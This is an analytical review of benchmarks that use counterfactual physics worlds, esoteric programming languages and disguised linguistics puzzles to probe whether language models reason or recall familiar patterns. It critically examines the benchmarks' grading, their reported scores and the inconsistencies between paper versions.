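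A model that only increased the distance between the bodies from 1 to 1.1 would learn very little. At 1.1, the true law gives a force of 6.93 and the inverse-square law gives 6.61, a difference of 5% that noise could easily hide. If the model then reports an inverse-square law, its answer alone doesn't show whether it relied on the textbook law or collected data that fit both laws.

### When the question states the premise

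In the simplest design, researchers tell the model how an imagined world differs from the real one and ask what would follow. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 such questions for a test called WhatIfBench, drawing on sites such as Quora, Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and *xkcd What If*. About half the questions cover science and technology, and the rest cover history and society or a mixture. One example premise is that smartphones never became widespread.

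Many different answers to such a question can be good, so there is no answer key and GPT-5.4 does the grading. It first breaks each answer into claims and the causal links between them. One score is the share of these links that GPT-5.4, on a second reading, finds explicitly stated in the answer. The other comes from a rubric written for each question, which covers keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and handling uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two. Wang and colleagues also looked for particular faults in weak answers, meaning those that scored below 60:

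| Model | Final score | Weak answers that drift from the premise | Weak answers with gaps in the causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% |

Drifting from the premise is the fault closest to letting real-world facts intrude. Every model left gaps in its causal chains more often than it drifted, and GPT-5.5 drifted much less than the others.

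WhatIfBench has no matching questions about the real world, so these scores do not show that an altered premise makes questions harder. A model that leaves gaps when it explains a world without smartphones might leave as many when it explains how smartphones spread. The grading is also very strict. GPT-5.4 is instructed to reject any link the answer leaves implicit and to choose the lower rubric score when in doubt. People who checked samples of the extracted links judged about 90% of them valid, but the models averaged only 54% to 66% on the link score.

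The ranking is more reliable than the scores. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order when it repeated the grading, but the final scores differed by 0.63 points on average. GPT-5.4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between different people's scores.

### Working out a law from written observations

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), the model must infer an unstated physical law from 10 to 12 plain descriptions of what an observer would see. It proposes rules that explain all the descriptions, rewrites the rules in a usable form, predicts what will happen in new situations, and reviews its own work. Each stage takes place in a new conversation that contains only the model's earlier answers.

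In the first of three worlds, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv). A push of 6 units on a body of mass 2 moves it at speed 3 from the first instant, and the body stops when the push ends. After four seconds of pushing, it has travelled 12 units. Under the usual law, F = ma, it would have travelled 24 units and would keep moving after the push ended. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and every substance moves towards its natural place. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second.

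Each model had five trials in each world. To pass, it had to give correct rules, rewrite them correctly and make correct predictions throughout. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to be well organised.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

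In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials and failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised. Gemini's rules failed in four trials, and Zhang reports that it had reintroduced F = ma. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because Gemini's predictions all passed in three of those four trials, even though it made them from the rules that were judged faulty. Also, none of the three models' 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction of change with the size that F = ma would give.

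Some of the failures may come from the marking, which can penalize a model for mentioning knowledge it has correctly set aside. Models were not allowed to use words such as "inertia" or "acceleration", even to say that the concept did not apply. In one Aristotelian trial, Claude wrote that it would not use the standard answer about a feather and an iron ball, and Zhang counted this as a leak of standard physics.

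Decay World gives better evidence of intrusion because the errors are numerical. In one of its observations, a weight on a spring swings 10 centimetres at first and 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, which fits 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰. All 60 numerical predictions about new situations had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. According to Zhang, the models most often assumed that an unstated energy was losing 1% per second and calculated the other quantities from it. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so on that assumption the swing after 100 seconds would be 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 6.1 centimetres.

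However, the rule of this world contradicts itself. If the radius of an orbit loses 1% in a second, the area it encloses loses about 2%, so the two cannot both follow the rule. A model that applies the 1% loss to one quantity and derives another from it may reason sensibly and still get a different number from the answer key. How many of the 23 errors this explains depends on the quantities in the questions.

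A Claude model and a GPT model judged every answer, and a person settled their disagreements. The person sided with Claude in 10 of 12 disputed cases in the F = mv world, but with GPT in 14 of 17 in Aristotle's world, so using either model alone would have distorted the results in at least one world. In Decay World, the GPT judge sometimes flagged forbidden words that the answer did not contain, or words that were not on the forbidden list.

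The models were no better at judging their own work. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained an error in the rules or predictions, and in 22 of them the model reviewed its work and reported no errors.

### Running experiments on altered textbook laws

Unlike the tests described so far, in which the model works with what it is given, *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose its own experiments. The researchers started from 12 textbook laws, including gravitation, Hooke's law of springs and Snell's law of refraction, and changed an operator or exponent to make "easy" altered laws. Further changes produced medium and hard ones, for a total of 108. They also adjusted the units of each law's constant to keep the equation physically consistent.

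The model enters values such as two masses and a distance, and the program returns the force. Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the most basic setting, the program returns the output of the altered law directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a simple or complex system. The program might return only a body's motion, for example, and the model would have to work out the force using other equations given in the prompt.

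The table gives accuracy for some of the 11 models, averaged over four runs:

| Model | Easy law alone | Hard law alone | Hard law in a complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2% | 36.8% | 2.8% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 40.3% | 75.9% |

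The three reasoning models did far better than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. When the law stood alone, GPT-5 scored only 2.8 points lower on hard laws than on easy ones, although the hard laws are further from the textbook. Its score on the hard laws fell by 47.2 points when they were put into a complex system. The laws are the same in both settings, so their strangeness alone cannot explain that drop. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.4 points lower on hard laws than on easy ones, but hard laws are also more complicated equations, so this drop need not come from intrusion either.

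Models did not consistently do worst on the most familiar laws, although one might expect this if intrusion were the main problem. Average accuracy was 48.6% for altered gravitation, one of the best results, but only 19.9% for altered Hooke's law, which is equally familiar. It was lowest, at 18.1%, for the Bose-Einstein distribution, the most obscure law in the set.

A second version of the test let models write and run code. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 5.8% to 18.9%, so arithmetic had been part of its difficulty, though evidently not most of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models used code to fit a curve and stopped looking once they had a reasonable fit. Of the code GPT-5-mini ran, 69% was for fitting functions, compared with 26% for GPT-4.1, though the researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

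Noise was another obstacle. Even the smallest amount they tried, a noise level of 0.0001, cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%.

Here too, a language model grades the answers, judging whether the submitted equation is equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of physical constants. It agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses the same tasks with Gemini 4 Argon as the judge, so one Gemini model judges laws proposed by other Gemini models. This is less worrying than it would be for essays, because whether two equations are equivalent has a definite answer.

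### Worlds with something missing from view

Part of the task in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is to find which quantities matter, whereas NewtonBench gives the model this information. The 22 worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* contain moving particles, mostly under unfamiliar laws. Some have invisible particles, some have a force that changes over time, and one has a constant drift through space. The prompt includes a warning that the physics may differ from ours.

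The model places test particles, chooses when to measure them, and receives noisy measurements of their positions and velocities. After at most 16 rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new paths. To pass, the model needs a program error below 10% of the natural variation in the paths and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the explanations against a rubric written by experts.

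Eleven models made five attempts at each world. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average pass rate for one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 show how much the choice of experiment matters. In this world, the force regularly switches between attraction and repulsion. In one attempt, Claude noticed that the particles' velocities were oscillating, measured them over a longer time, and found the law in four rounds. In the other, it guessed early on that the force fell as 1/r. It then measured only over shorter and shorter times, too short to reveal the switching, and submitted its guess in round 5 with 11 rounds unused. Its assumption that the law stays the same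 over time may well have come from textbook physics, but it was not simply repeating our law of gravity, which is not a 1/r law.

In another published failure, similar to the worked case above, DeepSeek-R1 studied a screened force but reported that it was inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5. Such a law can match the true force over a short range of distances, but it predicts far too strong a force further out. The judge gave the explanation 3 out of 10.

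A third example raises doubts about the grading. The hidden law was a "fractional" version of gravity, and Qwen3.5 reported an ordinary inverse-square force. Its predictions were extremely accurate, but the judge gave the explanation only 5 out of 10 for missing the fractional law. In a flat world, a fractional law of order α produces a force proportional to

1/r^(3 − 2α).

This is the 1/r force of ordinary two-dimensional gravity when α = 1, the power-1.5 law when α = 3/4, and exactly the inverse-square law when α = 1/2. If α was close to 1/2 in this world, as the accurate predictions suggest, Qwen had found the correct force and lost marks for describing it in simpler terms. The judge's comment also wrongly links the inverse-square law to the ordinary two-dimensional equation, which gives 1/r.

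Wiemann and colleagues considered whether their judge favours its own family of models. Simple favouritism seems unlikely, because the judge rated GPT-5.5's explanations above those of Claude Opus 4.7 when both had 2, 4 or 8 rounds, and rated Claude's higher only at 16. The average explanation scores at 16 rounds were 0.61 for Claude and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, each with a standard error of 0.03, so that difference may be due to chance.

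### Intrusion, experimenting, fitting or coding

A model that fails to find an altered law might have failed to find the real one too, so the failure alone does not show that knowledge of the real law interfered. A matching task with real physics controls for this. *SciGame* (2026) sets discovery tasks in both the real world and a counterfactual one, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes a similar comparison.

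As with believable and unbelievable conclusions in syllogisms, the difference between the two scores mixes help from memory on the real law with harm on the altered one. To separate them, the tester can also replace the names of the quantities with arbitrary ones:

| | Familiar names (mass, distance, force) | Arbitrary names (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| Real law | Memory can supply the answer | The data have to supply the answer, unless the model recognises the equation |
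| Altered law | Memory can supply the wrong answer | The data have to supply the answer |

If a model finds altered laws more often under arbitrary names than under familiar ones, the familiar names were misleading it. If it finds them equally often, interference from the real laws is probably not what holds it back. Suppose it finds 80% of real laws and 50% of altered ones under familiar names, and 50% of both under arbitrary names. The 30-point gap then comes entirely from the familiar names helping it find the real laws. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this comparison, since it controls how much prior knowledge the model receives about each problem.

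DiscoverPhysics includes one world with a familiar law, inverse-square attraction. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two best models overall, did worse there than other models. Expecting an inverse-square law cannot have hurt them, because it was the right answer. The warning in the prompt may have made them too ready to look for something exotic, or they may have misjudged another part of the law, such as how the force depends on the particles' charges. In a published attempt, Claude Haiku 4.5 found the inverse-square form but wrongly concluded that the second particle's charge had no effect.

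To measure how much the choice of experiments matters, Wiemann and colleagues also had a program choose the particles' starting positions at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments, so some of their skill lies in choosing what to test. Open models did about equally well either way, and a better analysis of the same data might have helped them more than choosing the experiments did.

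GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction errors of any model, and they kept falling with more rounds. However, its pass rate and explanations hardly improved after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it settles on a law early and then adjusts the constants. In one world with invisible particles, it attributed the motion to a pull towards the centre and a flexible force from the visible particles, with five adjustable constants. Its predictions also failed in that world.

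The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the failed predictions of the two leading models by cause. GPT-5.5 mostly failed to consider the right kind of law, while Claude's failures had more varied causes, including poor experiments and poor monitoring of its own progress. Claude was classifying its own mistakes as well as a competitor's, so its classifications need an independent check.

Models also make coding errors, but these rarely decide the result in the published examples. One program from a Qwen model crashed because it returned predictions for 5 particles instead of 35. The accompanying explanation was completely wrong, so the program would have failed even without the crash. In a world with a constant drift, Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted a program that was too slow for the fitting tool, but the model had also missed the drift.

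The strongest models seem to fail more often because they run poor experiments and consider too narrow a range of hypotheses than because they fall back on familiar physics. These problems can overlap, since a model that expects a familiar law has less reason to run the experiment that would refute it. Falling back on familiar physics is easier to see in Zhang's worlds, where the model cannot run experiments and has only a few sentences in everyday language to work from.

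People show the same weakness in a number puzzle. Wason, the psychologist who devised the card problem, told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers go up by two and tried sets such as 10, 12, 14, which also fit the rule. The rule was only that the numbers increase, so trying 1, 2, 10 would have shown that the guess was too narrow. Ríos-García and colleagues, whom Wiemann and colleagues cite, found a similar habit in models. In written reasoning across eight scientific fields, the models ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised their conclusions after a refutation in only 26%.

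### Noticing an anomaly unprompted

The prompts in NewtonBench and DiscoverPhysics tell the model that there is a law to discover, but researchers seldom get such a clear signal. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) comes closer to their situation by letting models explore simulated rooms. The first room is a control with ordinary physics, three movable balls and a grey tile that doesn't affect their motion. Each of the next 14 rooms has one altered physical law. The control lets a tester count false alarms as well as discoveries.

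A model that explores freely can also miss an anomaly because it never creates the conditions in which the anomaly appears. Suppose that heavier balls fell faster. Dropping one ball would look normal unless the model timed the fall and had a value for the room's gravity to check it against. Dropping a heavy ball and a light one together would reveal the difference, but a model is unlikely to try this if it confidently predicts that they will land together. To find out whether the model failed to produce the evidence or failed to notice it, a tester can show it a recording of the two balls being dropped together. If the model points out the difference, the problem was its earlier exploration. If it describes the scene as normal, it has overlooked the evidence in the recording.

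## The same task in a rare or disguised language

A tester can give the model the rules of a rare programming language in a short manual, whereas in an invented physical world the model has to discover the rules. The tester then asks for a program that would be easy to write in a common language. If the model can write the program in Python but not in the rare language, the problem itself was not too hard. But the model may have failed because it had seen too little of the language or the language is hard to use.

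### Five esoteric languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, chose five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or experiments and hardly anyone uses for practical work:

| Language | What a program looks like |
|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, which the computer follows up, down, left or right |
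| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, with no variables |
| Shakespeare | A play in which the characters are variables and the adjectives in their dialogue set the values |

In Brainfuck, every memory cell starts at 0. The commands `>` and `<` move one cell right or left, and `+` and `-` add or subtract 1. A comma reads one character of input and stores its numerical code, and a full stop prints the character whose code is in the current cell. The computer repeats whatever is between `[` and `]` until the current cell reaches 0. This is a model's first attempt at adding two numbers:

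```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

Given the input "5 7", it runs as follows:

| Commands | What happens | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads the character "5", which has code 53 | 53 | 0 |
| `>,` | Moves right and reads the space, which has code 32 | 53 | 32 |
| `[<+>-]` | Adds 1 to the first cell and takes 1 from the second, 32 times | 85 | 0 |
| `<.` | Moves left and prints character 85, the letter "U" | 85 | 0 |

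The answer should be 12. The program adds correctly, but it adds character codes and reads the space as the second number. A correct program has to skip the space, convert digits into numbers, handle minus signs and multi-digit numbers, and convert the sum back into characters. Python has built-in functions for most of this.

Sharma and Chopra present the attempt as a real run, but the error messages printed with it don't fit the program. For this input, the messages report character 60 instead of 85. For another, they report that the program moved outside the memory, although it uses only the first two cells. If the interpreter (the software that runs the code) produced these messages, it misled the models.

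### At most nine problems out of 80

The benchmark has 80 standard exercises at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence within a list. A program has to pass six tests to count as correct. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the manuals and an interpreter. Those problems are therefore solvable, but there are no scores from other people to show how hard they are.

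These are the best scores in the revised version of May 2026, whichever method of prompting produced them:

| Model | Python | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh reasoning) | 100% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o4-mini | – | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.8% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
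| Kimi K2.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

The highest score was 11.2%, or nine problems out of 80. The models solved problems only at the easiest level. On Befunge-98, GPT-5.4's score rose from two problems to nine when it could see the test results and revise its program up to five times. Adding a second model to comment on the errors brought no further improvement.

Three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points (p = 0.505). Sharma and Chopra suggest that examples can't make up for missing knowledge of a language. But the examples they list are among the 80 test problems. The Whitespace examples include printing "Hello World" and adding two integers, yet no model solved any Whitespace problem. The models apparently failed to reproduce programs in their own prompts, which is hard to describe as a failure to reason.

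The first version of the paper, from March, suggested that models might have trouble handling spaces and tabs as text. The revised version rejects this explanation because the same systems can reproduce a correct program when given it as the start of an answer. It attributes the failures to the models adding visible text, such as headings, which the interpreter rejects. But according to the paper's description of Whitespace, an interpreter should ignore visible characters. Some programs would still have failed with an interpreter that did so, because the spaces and line breaks in a stray English sentence also count as commands.

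The Brainfuck manual has an error too. One of its sample programs is supposed to print the numbers 1 to 5, but on every pass it clears the cell it prints from and never refills it.

The two versions also list different models and different settings for the randomness of the answers. The March version lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, while the revised one lists GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Yet 22 of the 24 comparable scores for these three pairs of models on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 are identical in the two versions, including all eight for GPT. New runs would be very unlikely to match so closely, so one version probably has the wrong model names.

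Even the types of error are uncertain. The March version attributes 35% to 60% of errors in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 to programs that ran but gave the wrong output. The EsoLang-Bench website classes 93.4% of the Befunge-98 errors as runtime failures, such as infinite loops, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same runs.

### Rare or just difficult?

Sharma and Chopra estimated how rare each language is by counting public code repositories on GitHub. In the March version, Python has more than 10 million, and the esoteric languages have 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer. They argue that success on the test must come from reasoning, because developers have no commercial reason to train models on such languages.

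A repository count is a rough proxy for what a model was trained on. The revised version counts repositories by their topic tags, which are optional. A repository tagged "brainfuck" may contain an interpreter written in Python and no Brainfuck programs. A model developer can also generate practice programs and check them with an interpreter, without using any public code.

The counts don't predict the scores well either. Whitespace has 125 tagged repositories and a best score of 0%, while Befunge-98 has only 86 repositories and a best score of 11.2%. By the later count, Befunge-98 is well below the roughly 200 repositories under which the March version described a sharp drop in ability, yet it has the highest score of the five languages.

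The larger problem is that the languages are difficult as well as rare. Urban Müller created Brainfuck as a challenge to build the smallest possible compiler. It has only eight commands, and programmers have to construct everything else from them, so programs can become very long. In a later study, a program that correctly added two integers had 24,500 characters. If errors were independent, a model with 99.99% accuracy per character would have only a 9% chance of writing a program of that length without a mistake. Shorter solutions may exist, but the models also had a limit of 32,000 tokens and no general tools, so truncation could have caused some of the failures.

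In Appendix Q of the revised version, Sharma and Chopra reply to the objection that difficulty explains the gap. They point out that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and found new results in mathematics, and that models do well in Rust, a practical language less common than Python. They also cite a test in which accuracy fell gradually as problems needed more steps, whereas on Whitespace and Unlambda it fell to zero at the second level of difficulty. They conclude that scarce training data is probably the main cause, but accept that proving this would take a controlled experiment. Earlier in the same version, they describe the languages' exotic syntax as the more important cause.

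Most of this evidence doesn't address the objection that Brainfuck is a hard language to write in. The perfect scores in Python had already shown that the models could solve the problems. A long Brainfuck program is difficult because one wrong character can ruin it, whereas the difficulty of an olympiad proof is in finding the idea. Rust is a more relevant comparison, but it is both more common and more convenient than Brainfuck, so it doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of inconvenience.

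A rare language that resembles a common one makes a better comparison. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tests models on four other languages: Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. Sharma and Chopra report that solved examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a very terse language based on Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples can therefore help with a rare language, perhaps when they show the model how to adapt something it already knows. The two studies used different problems, so the similarity to Python may not be the only reason their results differ.

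### Coding agents and programs that write programs

In June 2026, the same researchers and a colleague published much higher scores in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). They tested coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order, kept its files from one problem to the next, and could run its code any number of times. It could submit each program to hidden tests up to three times. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

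| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% |

Whitespace, which no model could use at first, became the easiest of the four languages once models were given tools. Sharma and Chopra had linked the earlier 0% to a lack of training data. But if the revised version names its models correctly, GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100% with the same training, so a lack of data alone can't explain the original result.

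In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code rather than writing it directly. The researchers call this metaprogramming. For the addition problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program. The generator could name memory cells and reuse working code, so Opus no longer had to track every cell itself.

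When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus's from 64 to 27. Sharma and colleagues note on the project's website that scores for Whitespace and Shakespeare barely changed. Generators written in JavaScript worked about as well as those in Python.

GPT-5.4's three Brainfuck results suggest how much each kind of help contributed. The model solved five problems with up to five revisions, 29 when it could run its code freely but had to write Brainfuck directly, and 79 when it could also use a generator. The first test also differed from the later ones in other ways, including the prompts, so the rise from five to 29 is only a rough estimate of what running code adds.

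Weaker agents gained little from written advice to use a generator. Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. When the researchers also supplied working pieces of generator code, but no solutions to the test problems, Sonnet solved 64, GPT-5.4 mini 53, and Haiku only 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini needed help carrying out the idea, whereas Gick and Holyoak's participants mostly needed a hint that an earlier story was relevant.

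An agent that uses a generator still has to understand Brainfuck well enough to generate correct code, even if it has arguably turned the rare language back into a familiar one. Translating an unfamiliar problem into a familiar form is also often good reasoning. But the method may not be new to the models, because programmers have published compilers that turn other languages into Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect the training data, and they don't claim that the languages are strictly out of distribution.

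### A linguistics puzzle with different letters

A tester can avoid much of the difficulty of an esoteric language by keeping a natural language's grammar and changing only its spelling. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LINGOLY-TOO* with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A typical problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver works out the rules from these examples and uses them to translate something new. The solver doesn't need to know the language, but a model that already knows it can skip the reasoning.

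Here is a tiny puzzle of this kind in Turkish, with a disguised version:

| Meaning | Turkish | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| house | ev | og |
| without a house | evsiz | ogpur |
| salt | tuz | mir |
| without salt | tuzsuz | mirpir |
| road | yol | hez |
| without a road | ? | ? |

The ending for "without" is "siz" after "ev" and "suz" after "tuz", so its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word. No example has "o" as its last vowel, but speakers pronounce "o", like "u", with rounded lips and the tongue towards the back of the mouth, so the answer is "yolsuz". In the disguised version, "e" resembles "i" in the same two respects, so "hez" takes the same ending as "mir", and the answer is "hezpir".

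The disguise replaces each letter consistently, for example "s" with "p" and "z" with "r", but it can't replace vowels freely. Turkish pairs "e" with "i" and "o" with "u", so the disguise swaps one whole pair with the other. If it had replaced "o" with "a" while still replacing "u" with "i", the word for "road" would be "haz" and the answer "hazpir". A solver would have no reason to expect that answer, because "a" does not resemble "i" the way "e" does. It is closer to the "o" in "og", which would suggest "hazpur".

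Khouja and colleagues wrote separate replacement rules for each problem to preserve such relationships. They treated combinations like "th" as single units, kept people's names and any borrowed words that might help the solver, and removed the names of the languages. Each problem has up to six disguised versions, and the test has 6,995 small questions, including the originals. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and found that the same steps still solved every problem in it.

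### Original and disguised scores

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, while the highest score on the disguised ones was 48%, by GPT-5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with reasoning on and 30% with it off, and o3-mini scored 31% at high reasoning effort and 13% at low effort. On the disguised problems, GPT-5 solved 81% of the easiest questions but at most 31% of the hardest. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may be a poor guide to how current models perform.

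To see how much models could do without reasoning from the examples, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve each problem. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the disguised ones. In one case, it translated an English sentence into Welsh. The disguise seems to have removed this shortcut.

The gap between original and disguised scores tended to be larger for languages with more written text. This fits the idea that knowing a language raises a model's score on the original problems. Strange spelling alone probably wouldn't produce this pattern, since it should be about as awkward in a rare language as in a common one. The gap also appeared on problems from the 2025 olympiad that had not yet been published, so leaked answers can't be the only cause.

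Unfamiliar spelling may still account for part of the gap. In a randomised trial with 172 people on six of the easier problems, scores were 5.7% lower on the disguised versions. If this is in percentage points and the effect on models is the same size, it would explain about half of their 11-point gap. But the estimate is rough. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 15 points, which includes both no effect and one large enough to explain the whole gap. New spellings may also affect models differently from people, because they change how a model divides words into tokens.

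### What each test holds constant

EsoLang-Bench keeps the problem and the required output the same but changes the commands, how the computer runs them, and the length of the solution. LINGOLY-TOO keeps the grammar and the solution steps and mainly changes the letters, so its gap is easier to interpret. That gap measures how much a model loses when it can't use its knowledge of a language, while the gap on EsoLang-Bench tests whether the model can learn to work in a new one.

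A disguised version of Python would combine the two designs. The tester could replace Python's keywords, symbols and built-in names with arbitrary strings and give the model a full list of the replacements. This language would appear in no public repository, but its programs would have the same structure and about as many elements as ordinary Python. If models still solved nearly all 80 problems, unfamiliar names could not explain their low scores in the esoteric languages, and the awkwardness of those languages would be a better explanation. If their scores fell to around 10%, lack of familiarity would be the more likely cause. The model could also translate the disguised Python back into ordinary Python, as it could with the renamed planning problems, so the tester would need to check its written reasoning for this.

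## What the results say about reasoning and pattern-matching

A model that translates disguised Python back into ordinary Python can write correct programs without working in the new language. Reasoning about a problem differs from matching it to a familiar pattern in how the model reaches the answer. A score gap doesn't show which the model did, because several quite different processes can produce the same gap.

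### Four accounts of a right answer

The half-rate version of the pipes problem can illustrate these processes. One pipe fills an empty tank in 10 hours and another in 15, but whenever both are open, the slower one runs at half its usual rate. Together they fill it in 7.5 hours.

A model might recall an answer. If it has stored the textbook problem about two pipes that fill a tank in 3 and 6 hours, it may answer "2 hours" to any similar problem. It might instead use a form-bound procedure, a method triggered by the usual look of a pipes problem. Given pipes that take 10 and 15 hours, it would add 1/10 and 1/15 and get 6 hours.

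A model can also translate the question into a familiar one. A pipe that needs 15 hours at its full rate needs 30 at half that rate, so the question becomes an ordinary problem with pipes that take 10 and 30 hours, and the answer is 7.5 hours. Or the model may have a general procedure that works out each rate from whatever the question states. This also gives 7.5 hours, though unfamiliar terms may require more effort and cause more mistakes.

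The accounts make different predictions:

| | Recall | Form-bound procedure | Translation | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless names | Wrong | Wrong, if the names triggered the method | Right, if the model recognises the problem | Right, with some slips |
| A changed rule, stated openly | The usual answer | The result of the usual method | Right, if the model can convert the problem | Right, with some slips |
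| A famous puzzle, quietly altered | The old answer | The old method, often with the old answer | The old answer, if the model overlooks the alteration | Right |
| Length of the response | Short for both versions | Similar for both | Longer for the shifted version, perhaps with the mapping written out | Longer for the shifted version, especially if it has many steps |
| Typical mistake | An answer that ignores the numbers | The right answer to the seed question | A faulty mapping, or words from the original problem | Scattered slips |

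Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many planning tasks when the names were random, and it wrote more reasoning. It could have been translating the tasks into familiar terms or using a general procedure. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% to 30% on altered puzzles, which fits either a procedure tied to the puzzles' original form or a translation that missed the change. A model may also use different processes on different questions, or on different steps of the same question.

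### Letter strings with known training data

Each account depends on what was in the model's training data, which outsiders cannot check for most commercial models. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own models on an artificial task. The task uses two main operations on a string of letters. "Replace" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. For each question, the model has to apply two operations in order, writing the intermediate string and then the answer.

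In one experiment, the models were trained on replace–replace, replace–rotate and rotate–replace. They scored 100% on these combinations but 0.01% on rotate–rotate, even though they always got the intermediate string right. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models imitated the most similar combination from training. Rotating APPLE twice gives PPLEA, then PLEAP. A model that follows the first rotation with a replacement, as in the training data, gets CCYRN instead.

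Even the 0.01% may be coincidence, because a few strings, such as ANAN, give the same result under either operation. If all the strings had four letters, 26 of the 456,976 possibilities would do this, or about 0.006%.

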